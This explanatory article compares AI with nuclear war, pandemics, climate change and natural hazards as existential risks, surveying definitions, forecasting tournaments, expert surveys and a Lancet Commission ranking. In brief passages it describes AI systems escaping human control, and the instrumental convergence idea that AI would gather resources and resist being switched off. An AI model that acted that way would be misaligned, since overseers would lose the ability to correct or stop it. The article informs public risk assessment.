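# AI as One of Several Existential Risks, and How Public Attention Is Divided Among Them

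## What does it mean to call AI one existential risk among several?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is one of several dangers that researchers and governments discuss as possible causes of human extinction, or of a disaster on a comparable scale. The others are usually nuclear war, pandemics, extreme climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes, whose eruptions are large enough to disturb the global climate. People most often connect extinction from AI with loss of control, where AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. But AI could also make a war between nuclear powers more likely, or help somebody make a biological weapon.

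Naming AI next to nuclear war raises the questions of whether the two are equally dangerous and whether the world worries about them in the right proportion. Arguments over these questions often go wrong at the start because people mean different outcomes by "existential".

### Existential, extinction, global catastrophic

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Yale, introduced the term "existential risk" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, which sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, genocide is local and terminal, and thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal, meaning that the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's 2013 definition refers to the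 potential for *desirable* development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord simplified the idea further, defining an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", whether through extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, or an inescapable dystopia.

Ord and Bostrom both require an existential catastrophe to be permanent, which excludes many disasters. Ord excludes "new dark ages", even though they would be terrible. Bostrom excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade.

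Extinction risk, the risk that every human dies, is narrower than existential risk. Global catastrophic risk is wider and covers very large worldwide harm that humanity might well survive. It is easy to find cases that fall under one term but not another.

- A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would be a global catastrophe. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that the famine after such a war could kill more than two billion people. Bostrom used this very war as an example of something that is *not* an existential risk, since humanity as a whole could recover.
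- A world government that used advanced surveillance to make itself impossible to overthrow, and then stopped all progress for good, would be an existential catastrophe. Nobody need die in it.
- If humans died out but left successors whose lives were as worthwhile as ours, that would be extinction, yet perhaps not an existential catastrophe. Ord's wording leaves room for "successors to Homo sapiens", in a passage that Convergence Analysis, in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes.

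AI makes the case of successors more relevant than it looks. A superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than any person, would itself be intelligent and would come from Earth. So Bostrom's first clause, read literally, does not cover a superintelligence that killed everybody and continued to exist. Bostrom still classifies that scenario as extinction, presumably because the machine in his example, which turns the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem, achieves nothing that anyone would value.

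The cut-off for a global catastrophe is looser still. The web page for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, treats 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage as too little and 10 million deaths or $10 trillion as enough. The editors saw no need to set an exact line in between. COVID-19 qualifies by that standard, since the World Health Organization put excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 at about 15 million. Yet *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) describes the pandemic only as one of the events closest to a global catastrophe in recent history. It uses a common definition that requires the death of a significant fraction of all humans, or a comparable loss of well-being.

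In 2022 the U.S. Congress defined "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, a definition now in Title 6 of the U.S. Code. This is narrower than the definitions Bostrom and Ord use, which also cover outcomes such as a permanent dictatorship. So an American official and an Oxford philosopher can disagree about the size of "existential risk from AI" even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.

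A deeper problem with the broad definition is that somebody has to decide what counts as lost potential. One of Bostrom's categories of existential disaster is a future in which human life continues but never develops into "posthumanity", a condition in which technology has transformed human life. Plenty of people would be content with such a future if it were comfortable. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, object that any definition based on lost value ties the whole field to one group's values. They want researchers to study extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethics of which futures are good.

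Moving from "extinction" to "existential" risk should push AI up the list relative to asteroids, even without new evidence about either. A powerful AI system, or a small group controlling one, could conceivably govern people in a permanent dystopia, whereas an asteroid can only kill people or wreck a civilisation. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of *The Precipice* notes that permanent dystopia seems to account for a larger share of the risk from AI than of the other risks.

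### Who is on the list, and how AI got there

Extinction by machine is an older idea than extinction by nuclear weapon. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) credits Samuel Butler's 1863 essay *Darwin Among the Machines* with the first mention of self-improving machines bringing humanity to an end. Earlier still, in Mary Shelley's 1826 novel *The Last Man*, everyone but the narrator dies, mostly of plague. These were literary speculations. Scientists took up the subject in earnest after 1945, and they worried about nuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other signatories warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race", chiefly through radioactive fallout.

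In 1983, a group of scientists that included the astronomer Carl Sagan described a different mechanism, nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, block sunlight for a long time and ruin harvests even in countries that no missile had hit. Sagan also argued that if a nuclear war might end the species, its harm included all the generations that would never be born, which made it morally different from a war that killed hundreds of millions.

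By then some writers had begun to treat the dangers as a set. Beard and Bronson name Isaac Asimov's *A Choice of Catastrophes* as the first non-fiction book to cover the entire range. The philosopher John Leslie surveyed the hazards again in *The End of the World* (1996) and connected them to the "doomsday argument", a disputed probabilistic argument that people underestimate the chance of early extinction. The astronomer Martin Rees stressed in *Our Final Century* (2003) that floods, earthquakes and disease did the worst damage for most of history, but people caused the greatest catastrophes of the twentieth century.

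Bostrom (2002) placed AI fourth in a rough ranking of dangers by how likely each was to cause extinction. The first three were deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in. Bostrom offered this speculative ranking only as a basis for discussion. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) brought together 25 experts on a range of dangers that included "general artificial intelligence". Popular books such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Ord's *The Precipice* then brought the subject to a wider audience.

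Four lists show how the risks included have changed. Two are Bostrom's and the one Congress wrote into law. The others are the list of twelve risks in *This is How the World Ends* (2015), from the news site Common Dreams, and the list in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND.

| Danger | Bostrom, 2002 | Common Dreams, 2015 | U.S. Code, 2022 | RAND, 2024 |
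|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes, natural and engineered separately | Yes, with synthetic biology as a separate entry | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Only as runaway warming | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Yes | Yes | Not by name | Yes |
| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervolcanoes | No, as too unlikely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nanotechnology | Yes, ranked first | Yes | Not by name | No |

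Nanotechnology was the top entry in 2002 but was not on RAND's list in 2024. In 2022, Congress referred only to "emerging technologies", but two years later AI had its own entry. Such lists partly reflect what seemed alarming when they were written, so being on one is weak evidence of how dangerous something is.

Most authors divide existential risks into natural ones (asteroids, supervolcanoes, diseases that arise without human help) and human-made ones (nuclear war, climate change, engineered diseases, AI). The division matters because the two groups have different kinds of evidence. Humans have survived natural hazards for about two thousand centuries, and Ord argues from this that the chance of natural extinction in any one century must be low. Human-made risks have no comparable record. Nuclear weapons have existed for about eighty years, and a machine more capable than people in every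 respect would have no track record.

The distinction between natural and human-caused risks isn't perfectly clear. Air travel and dense cities help a natural virus spread, and a volcanic eruption does more harm to a society that depends on long supply chains than to one that grows its own food. Jehn and colleagues cite work that challenges the idea of a "natural" global catastrophe.

The Future of Humanity Institute's page gives a physical reason and a practical one for grouping such different risks together. Asteroid impacts, eruptions and nuclear war would all throw soot and fine particles into the atmosphere, so studying one informs the study of the others. People also have to compare the risks, because "Attention is scarce" and "Mitigation is costly". Most institutions have not been built to make that comparison. After writing about existential risk for a United Nations report, Ord remarked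 in a note on the institute's website that the UN already did a good deal on single risks, such as nuclear and biological ones, but less on existential risk as a whole.

### The sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known comparison of AI with other dangers, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

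Hundreds of people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Bill Gates and Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign, and neither did Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio.

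Some of the less famous signatories are more interesting for comparing risks, because they had spent their careers on other dangers on the list. Alan Robock is a climate scientist who has spent much of his career modelling nuclear winter. Angela Kane was the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Christine Parthemore runs a centre on strategic weapons, and Bill McKibben is best known for campaigning on climate change. They were willing to see AI placed beside those dangers, which is some evidence against the idea that only AI specialists hold this view. It doesn't show what most experts on nuclear war or climate think, because the signatories were self-selected.

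In the statement, "alongside" puts AI in a group of risks that deserve priority, without ranking them or asserting that they are equal in size. The statement contains no probability, date or policy. It also leaves open how AI might cause extinction, although *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave a reporter a list of "numerous pathways", including the use of AI to create bioweapons. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, while pandemics and nuclear war are called "societal-scale risks", so a signatory could believe that no nuclear war would ever kill everyone. Climate change does not appear, but "such as" marks the two named dangers as examples.

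The publicity made two stronger claims that are not in the sentence people signed. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War", and in the text Hendrycks called for "the same level of effort" that the world had given to nuclear risks. A reader who learned of the statement from this headline could easily think that Hinton or Robock had endorsed an estimate of the risk's size.

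### Size, attention and the value of more effort

The press release combines three claims that the wider debate also often merges, though a person can accept any one of them and reject the other two. The headline is about how large the risk is. The preamble to the statement is about attention, with the stated aims of making severe risks easier to discuss and showing how many people took them seriously. Hendrycks's remark is about what the world should do next.

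The size of a risk depends on how likely the outcome is and how bad it would be. Ord, for instance, thinks AI is much more likely than nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century, but there is no set of past extinctions to check such a judgement against.

Attention to a risk includes worry, news coverage, research and money, which need not rise and fall together or match the size of the risk. In the foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic, Rees complains that people fret about carcinogens in food and one-in-a-million train crashes, while most were "in denial" about the far greater risk of dying in a nuclear war. Jehn and colleagues found that publications mentioning existential or global catastrophic risk rose from about ten in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, with AI the most common subject and climate change close behind. Nuclear war did not form a cluster of its own. But the search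 caught only documents that use one of those two phrases, which someone writing about deterrence or arms control has little reason to use, so the result does not show that scholars neglect nuclear war.

The value of further effort depends on how much the next dollar or year of work would reduce the danger. Suppose one risk has a 5 percent chance of ending civilisation, and another billion dollars would lower that to 4.99 percent. A second risk has a 1 percent chance, and the same money would lower it to 0.9 percent. The second risk is one-fifth as large, but the money does ten times as much good there. Because such reductions are so hard to measure, people often rely on neglectedness, meaning how few resources a problem receives, on the theory that the cheapest and most useful work gets done first. But neglectedness is only a sign that more effort would help, since some problems get little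 money because nobody knows what to do with it.

Asteroids show that even a small risk can be well worth reducing. In 2002 Bostrom called the chance that an impact would wipe out humanity "real but very small", and noted that astronomers had catalogued only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous bodies. Since then they have tracked about 95 percent of the asteroids more than a kilometre across. The danger was always small, but telescopes were cheap and the task was clear, so the effort bought a lot of safety for the money. Now that most of those large asteroids have been found, another telescope doing the same job will add much less safety.

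## How likely is extinction from AI, compared with nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

The best-known estimates of human extinction risk this century all rank AI first or joint first among the possible causes, but the probabilities vary widely. In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10 percent. Two years later the median superforecaster (someone with a measured record of unusually accurate near-term predictions) put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent. The same superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

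These figures are all judgements made several years ago. The historical record sets a firm limit on the risk only for natural hazards.

### A ceiling on natural risk

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall estimated an upper limit on the rate of human extinction from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If natural causes had the same chance r of ending the species each year, the chance of surviving that long would be at most (1 − r)^200,000. If r were 1 in 14,000, the chance of survival would be less than one in a million, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. If r were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 percent, so the true rate is probably lower than 1 in 87,000 too. Over a century, the two rates amount to about 0.7 percent and 0.1 percent. The longer record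 of the genus *Homo* lowers the likely upper limit to roughly 0.01 percent a century.

Humanity's record of survival may bias the estimate, because people can only observe a past in which humans survived. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered this bias and thought it unlikely to change the result. Their limits are also consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals and the lifespans of other early human species.

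The argument works because asteroids and volcanoes are about as dangerous now as they were 100,000 years ago. The record of newer dangers is too short to prove much about their risk. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if something has not happened in N years, you can be 95 percent confident that its yearly chance is below 3/N. In 2022 the world had gone 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, which gives a ceiling of 3.9 percent a year. A yearly risk that high would make a catastrophe by 2100 almost certain, so the ceiling rules out very little. Machines more capable than people do not exist yet, so for them N is zero and the formula gives no answer.

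### The estimates side by side

The oldest figures in the table below come from the *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, an informal questionnaire that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave to people at a conference in Oxford in 2008. Ord, a philosopher, gives his own estimates in *The Precipice*. The last two columns are medians from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar's summary, written with the institute, reports most of the tournament's results, and Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports those for disease.

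| | 2008 survey | Ord, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Experts on each risk, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left |
| By | 2100 | 2120 | 2100 | 2100 |
| AI | 5% | 10% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 1% | 0.1% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered diseases | 2% | 3.3% | 0.01% | 1% |
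| Natural diseases | 0.05% | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | No figure | 0.1% | No figure | No figure |
| Asteroids, eruptions and similar | No figure | 0.01% | 0.0043% | 0.004% |
| All causes | 19% | 17% | 1% | 6% (all experts) |

In 2008 AI shared first place with weapons built by nanotechnology, which also got 5 percent.

Ord's figures cover more outcomes than the others. If an AI system took permanent control and left a million people alive, that would count towards Ord's 10 percent but not towards the tournament's numbers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord asking readers not to take the estimates as precise, since "their purpose is to show the right order of magnitude".

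Estimates of how likely AI is to cause extinction relative to nuclear war vary less than estimates of either probability. The 2008 survey, the superforecasters and the experts all put AI at about five times as likely as nuclear war, but Ord puts it at a hundred times. Hadshar remarks that Ord and the superforecasters agree on the ratios between risks. That is roughly true of nuclear war compared with natural hazards, but plainly false of AI compared with nuclear war.

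The estimates disagree on how to rank the risks below AI. Ord thought engineered diseases were about thirty times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was seven times as dangerous as engineered diseases. The experts also ranked engineered diseases higher, but by a much smaller margin than Ord, and their 1 percent estimate for engineered diseases comes from just seven people.

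For climate change, the only figure in the table is Ord's. According to AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020), Ord gave it the same 1 in 1,000 as nuclear war because warming could turn out much worse than many expect. John Halstead's 2022 report *Climate Change & Longtermism* put the indirect risk, for example through wars that warming helps to cause, at around 1 in 100,000. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), Ord judged that the risk from climate change was falling, thanks to progress on emissions and better knowledge of how the climate responds to them, but that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

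### Killing a tenth of humanity

The institute also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of one by 2100, at 4 percent, followed by AI at 2.13 percent, natural diseases at 1 percent and engineered diseases at 0.8 percent. The experts still ranked AI first, at 12 percent, with nuclear war at 8 percent.

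AI stands out largely because forecasters think an AI catastrophe is more likely to end in extinction. Dividing the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by their median probability of catastrophe gives a crude estimate that about one nuclear catastrophe in fifty would cause human extinction, compared with more than one AI catastrophe in six.

Participants' written arguments help explain the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports forecasters' arguments that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that nobody has much reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or a remote Pacific island. Whether people there would survive the aftermath depends on nuclear winter. Some participants thought a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic one, while others doubted that even a global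 war would.

Sceptics made a similar point about AI, arguing that millions of people live in remote places and a machine would gain little by hunting them down. Those who worried more replied that it might not have to, because in pursuing some other goal it could use up resources that people need or make the environment uninhabitable.

### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described the design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" for anything from annoyance to extinction. They recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. About 30 of the experts worked on AI, but only 13 or 14 each on nuclear weapons and biological risks. Everyone had to answer the questions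 about extinction and catastrophe, plus a random selection of 45 shorter-term ones.

Forecasting then went through four stages.

1. Each person made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They discussed the questions and revised their numbers.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
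4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

Participants also had to explain their reasoning, and wrote more than five million words. Teammates voted on who gave the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash prizes.

Paying people to be accurate about 2100 is harder. For short-term questions, the institute set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. For distant ones, it asked people to predict what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and scored them on that. There is some evidence for this method. In an earlier experiment, Karger and colleagues split 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One had no incentive, one earned money for matching the true outcome, and one earned money for matching what superforecasters said. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid group. However, the tournament's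 headline figures are mostly people's own beliefs, which carried no reward for accuracy.

The funders worried that months of discussion about extinction from disease might generate dangerous ideas, so participants answered those questions privately, in surveys before and after the tournament, and gave no reasons. The disease rows in the table, unlike the other rows, therefore come from people who had not debated the questions.

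Experts and superforecasters gave practically the same answer for asteroids and other natural hazards, where there is data to work from, so the experts were not simply gloomier about everything. The two groups also differed little over how fast AI would improve. The median expert expected "advanced AI", defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2060. They disagreed about what would happen next. Experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave only 2 or 3 percent.

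Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when Hadshar and colleagues asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. When they imagined dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war first and AI second in their final answers.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Before any discussion, superforecasters estimated a 0.5 percent chance of extinction from AI, and AI experts estimated 6 percent. By the end of the discussion, the superforecasters' estimate had fallen to 0.38 percent and the experts' to 3 percent. This halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger wasn't sure that the arguments had caused the changes.

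The format may explain some of the failure. Participants commented on an online platform and never had to meet or call each other. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023), several participants remembered thin or slow exchanges. One recalled that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, by which time the original reasoning had faded. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Both sides also seem unlikely to have learned much from the arguments Karger described, in which an expert cited Ord's book and a superforecaster answered that this was one random philosopher's opinion.

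*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests another explanation, that people may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, especially on questions that would not be settled soon enough to prove them wrong. In support, it reports that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but ordinary ones for the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

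The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with a smaller group and much more time. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers 22 people, half of them "sceptics" and half "concerned", who each spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the subject. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25 percent, and the sceptics put it at 0.1 percent. Karger thought the two groups understood each other's arguments well by the end, but their estimates barely changed.

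The organisers then searched for events before 2030 that should bring the groups closer together. The best one they found would narrow the 25-point gap by about one percentage point, which suggests that a few more years of news are unlikely to settle the argument.

But the groups were closer than they looked. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically valuable mental work by 2100. When the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters that included AI killing half of humanity, the concerned group put the probability at 40 percent and the sceptics put it at 30. Many of the sceptics apparently expected serious trouble from AI, but much later, which matters for policy because it leaves more time to prepare.

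### What the forecasters got wrong by 2025

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) assesses forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

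| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some teams had argued that deep learning, the method behind current AI, would need new breakthroughs, or that AI was going through another round of hype. Those views were reasonable then but are less convincing now.

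Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so the results don't show that superforecasters should defer to experts. On clean energy, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000, but the machines captured 10,000. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change.

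People who made more accurate short-term forecasts did not hold noticeably different views about extinction. The institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about each long-term risk. This makes sense because worried and unworried people mostly expected similar things to happen by 2025. Someone could also predict next year's AI test scores accurately without knowing whether people will keep control of much more capable systems in 2070.

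The wrong forecasts about AI are still informative, because participants had said how their views would change if AI came sooner. Superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey after the tournament gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.225 percent chance, which they raised to 1 percent if AI able to substitute fully for human labour arrived by 2070. The experts' estimate rose from 2 percent to 6 percent. By their own reasoning, faster progress should therefore raise both groups' estimates, but the groups would still disagree.

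### Surveys of AI researchers

The tournament had only about 30 AI experts. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed much larger groups of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. The median researcher gave a 5 percent chance that the long-run effect of human-level AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median was the same in all three surveys, although AI changed greatly between the first and the last.

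Estimates also varied widely around the median. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

Small changes in wording affected researchers' estimates. Asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power for humanity, the median researcher said 5 percent. Another group, asked for the chance that people's inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, gave a median of 10 percent. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome, so its probability cannot be higher than the total. The second group may have given a higher estimate because naming a cause made the disaster easier to picture.

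Only about 15 percent of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted in 2023 replied. People who find the subject important may be more likely to answer, which would raise the survey's estimates, though nobody knows by how much. People who work on AI also haven't necessarily thought about extinction. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off, which is one of the basic arguments for taking the danger seriously. Still, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

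### Do the numbers mean anything?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argued in 2024 that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past drivers, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Extinction by AI has neither a set of similar past cases nor a well-tested theory, so any estimate of its probability is a personal judgement expressed as a number. The earlier estimates for AI in Hadshar's list range from James Fodor's 0.0005 percent to Ord's 10 percent, a factor of 20,000. *Critical review of The Precipice* adds that people have long predicted the end of the world, and argues that Ord's figures for AI and engineered pandemics are both far too high.

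A good record on other questions doesn't help much in judging someone's forecasts of extinction, because common accuracy scores barely distinguish between very small probabilities. The Brier score, for example, squares the difference between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event never happens, someone who gave it a 70 percent chance gets a penalty of 0.49, someone who said 1 percent gets 0.0001, and someone who said one in a million gets almost no penalty. The last two forecasts differ by a factor of 10,000, but it would take a huge number of questions to find out which forecaster is better. Karger says that most forecasting research uses questions whose true probability lies between 20 and 80 percent. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, described forecasting tournaments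 as "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk.

In the institute's survey of the public, several hundred people gave a median estimate of 2 percent for the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, which is between the superforecasters' and the experts' estimates. The institute then showed the same people the real odds of some unlikely events, such as dying from a lightning strike, and asked again. Their median estimate fell to one in 30 million.

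The list may have helped people express what they already meant. Karger tried something similar on Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, who guessed that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. After hearing that lightning kills about one in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Or the list may only have shifted answers towards the numbers on it. When the institute removed the smallest odds, several people picked the smallest that remained, as if they wanted to say "very unlikely" and didn't mind which number they used.

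One of the institute's employees, commenting in a personal capacity, guessed that experts and superforecasters would shift their estimates less, because experts had mostly made up their minds already and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. That's plausible, but as of September 2024 the institute had not tested it. Experts may also have been influenced already by a particular number, since the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier forecasts, four of which were exactly 5 percent.

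The mix of participants may also have skewed the estimates. About 42 percent of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with only 9 percent of the superforecasters. That probably pushed the experts' estimates up. But Karger points out that the most worried specialists may have been too busy to spend months on a tournament, and that three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were nonsense. Either group's estimates could therefore be too high or too low, and the true risk may not lie between them.

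Karger replies that people who refuse to give a number are still making a judgement. Governments judge whether the chance of extinction from AI is big enough to deserve their time when they hold hearings on it, and also when they ignore it. Without figures, two officials can both call a risk "high" when one means 2 percent and the other means 40 percent, and never discover that they disagree. Karger's argument seems right even if the estimates are imprecise, since a rough number is more useful when it is stated and people can challenge it.

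Karger also suggests analyzing a decision with both groups' figures to see whether the answer changes. When the economist Matt Clancy studied whether faster science is good for the world, he found that the result depended heavily on whose forecasts he used. If a policy looks worthwhile at 0.38 percent as well as at 3 percent, nobody has to settle who is right before acting. But if it looks worthwhile only at 3 percent, the case for it depends on trusting about 30 AI experts over 88 superforecasters, and neither group has a track record on this question.

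## How do official and expert reviews rank AI against other threats?

Official and expert reviews rank AI as high as the top tier of threats to humanity and as low as 30th on a list of 33. The reviewers disagree about AI less than those rankings suggest, because they measured different things over different periods. One group estimated the years of healthy life lost by 2100. Another asked business leaders, officials and academics what worried them about the next two years, and a third considered only the use of AI in military decisions.

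The most ambitious of these reviews is the report of the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, published in the medical journal *The Lancet* in October 2026. The Commission's co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the UN Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who founded the Global Burden of Disease study, a worldwide count of the causes of illness and death. The Commission assessed AI and nuclear war with the kind of methods that health economists use to compare malaria with heart disease.

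Murray described the early meetings in a 2026 Stanford Medicine interview, *Christopher Murray on the Global Burden of Disease and the Hidden Threats*. The commissioners argued about whether it was reasonable to look as far ahead as 2100. The climate specialists said of course it was, since carbon released now will have effects for two or three centuries. AI was on the list from the beginning, and three years ago it caused "a lot of giggling".

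### A billion years of healthy life

The Commission measured health loss in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. According to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission used "threat" to mean one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy could still change. To be listed, a threat had to account for at least one billion DALYs between 2025 and 2100.

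COVID-19 caused the loss of roughly 500 million DALYs, so the threshold is equivalent to two such pandemics over 75 years. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the world lost about 2.8 billion DALYs in 2023 alone, and that the Commission's baseline forecast for the whole period is 246 billion. A threat therefore qualifies if it accounts for only about 0.4 percent of the forecast total.

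Accounts of the rule differ on which DALYs have to reach a billion. At the launch, Kanem spoke of the DALYs the Commission forecasts each threat will cause, while Dockrill describes the DALYs the world could avoid. If a disease did enormous harm that no policy would prevent, it would meet Kanem's version of the rule but not Dockrill's.

The Commission compared threats by their avoidable harm, which it calculated as the difference between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one for each threat. For climate change, the best case was about 1.8°C of warming and the worst was 4.4°C. The table gives the results for six of the 17 threats, mostly from Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

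| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) |
|---|---|
| Obesity, including poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

The other eleven are air pollution, antimicrobial resistance, childhood malnutrition, the collapse of international health aid, conventional war, alcohol, high blood pressure, naturally occurring pandemics, poor mental health, smoking and unhealthy ageing. Obesity, education and inequality have the largest avoidable losses of all, so AI ranks fourth at best.

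However, the Commission also drew its list as a pyramid, with AI and nuclear war together at the top because they are the only two threats listed that it thinks could cause human extinction by 2100. The report therefore ranks AI joint first by worst possible outcome, but no higher than fourth by the average loss that policy could prevent.

Most of the 17 would not count as global catastrophic risks under the usual definitions, which cover sudden harm on a huge scale, whereas smoking, for example, kills steadily. *Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) quotes Kanem calling the definition "deliberately inclusive". That choice makes sense because a health minister has to fund diabetes care and pandemic planning from the same budget, but it gives "catastrophic" an unusual meaning. In the June interview, Murray called climate change a serious risk but not "a catastrophic risk of the century".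 Four months later, the Commission listed it among 15 "major catastrophic" threats.

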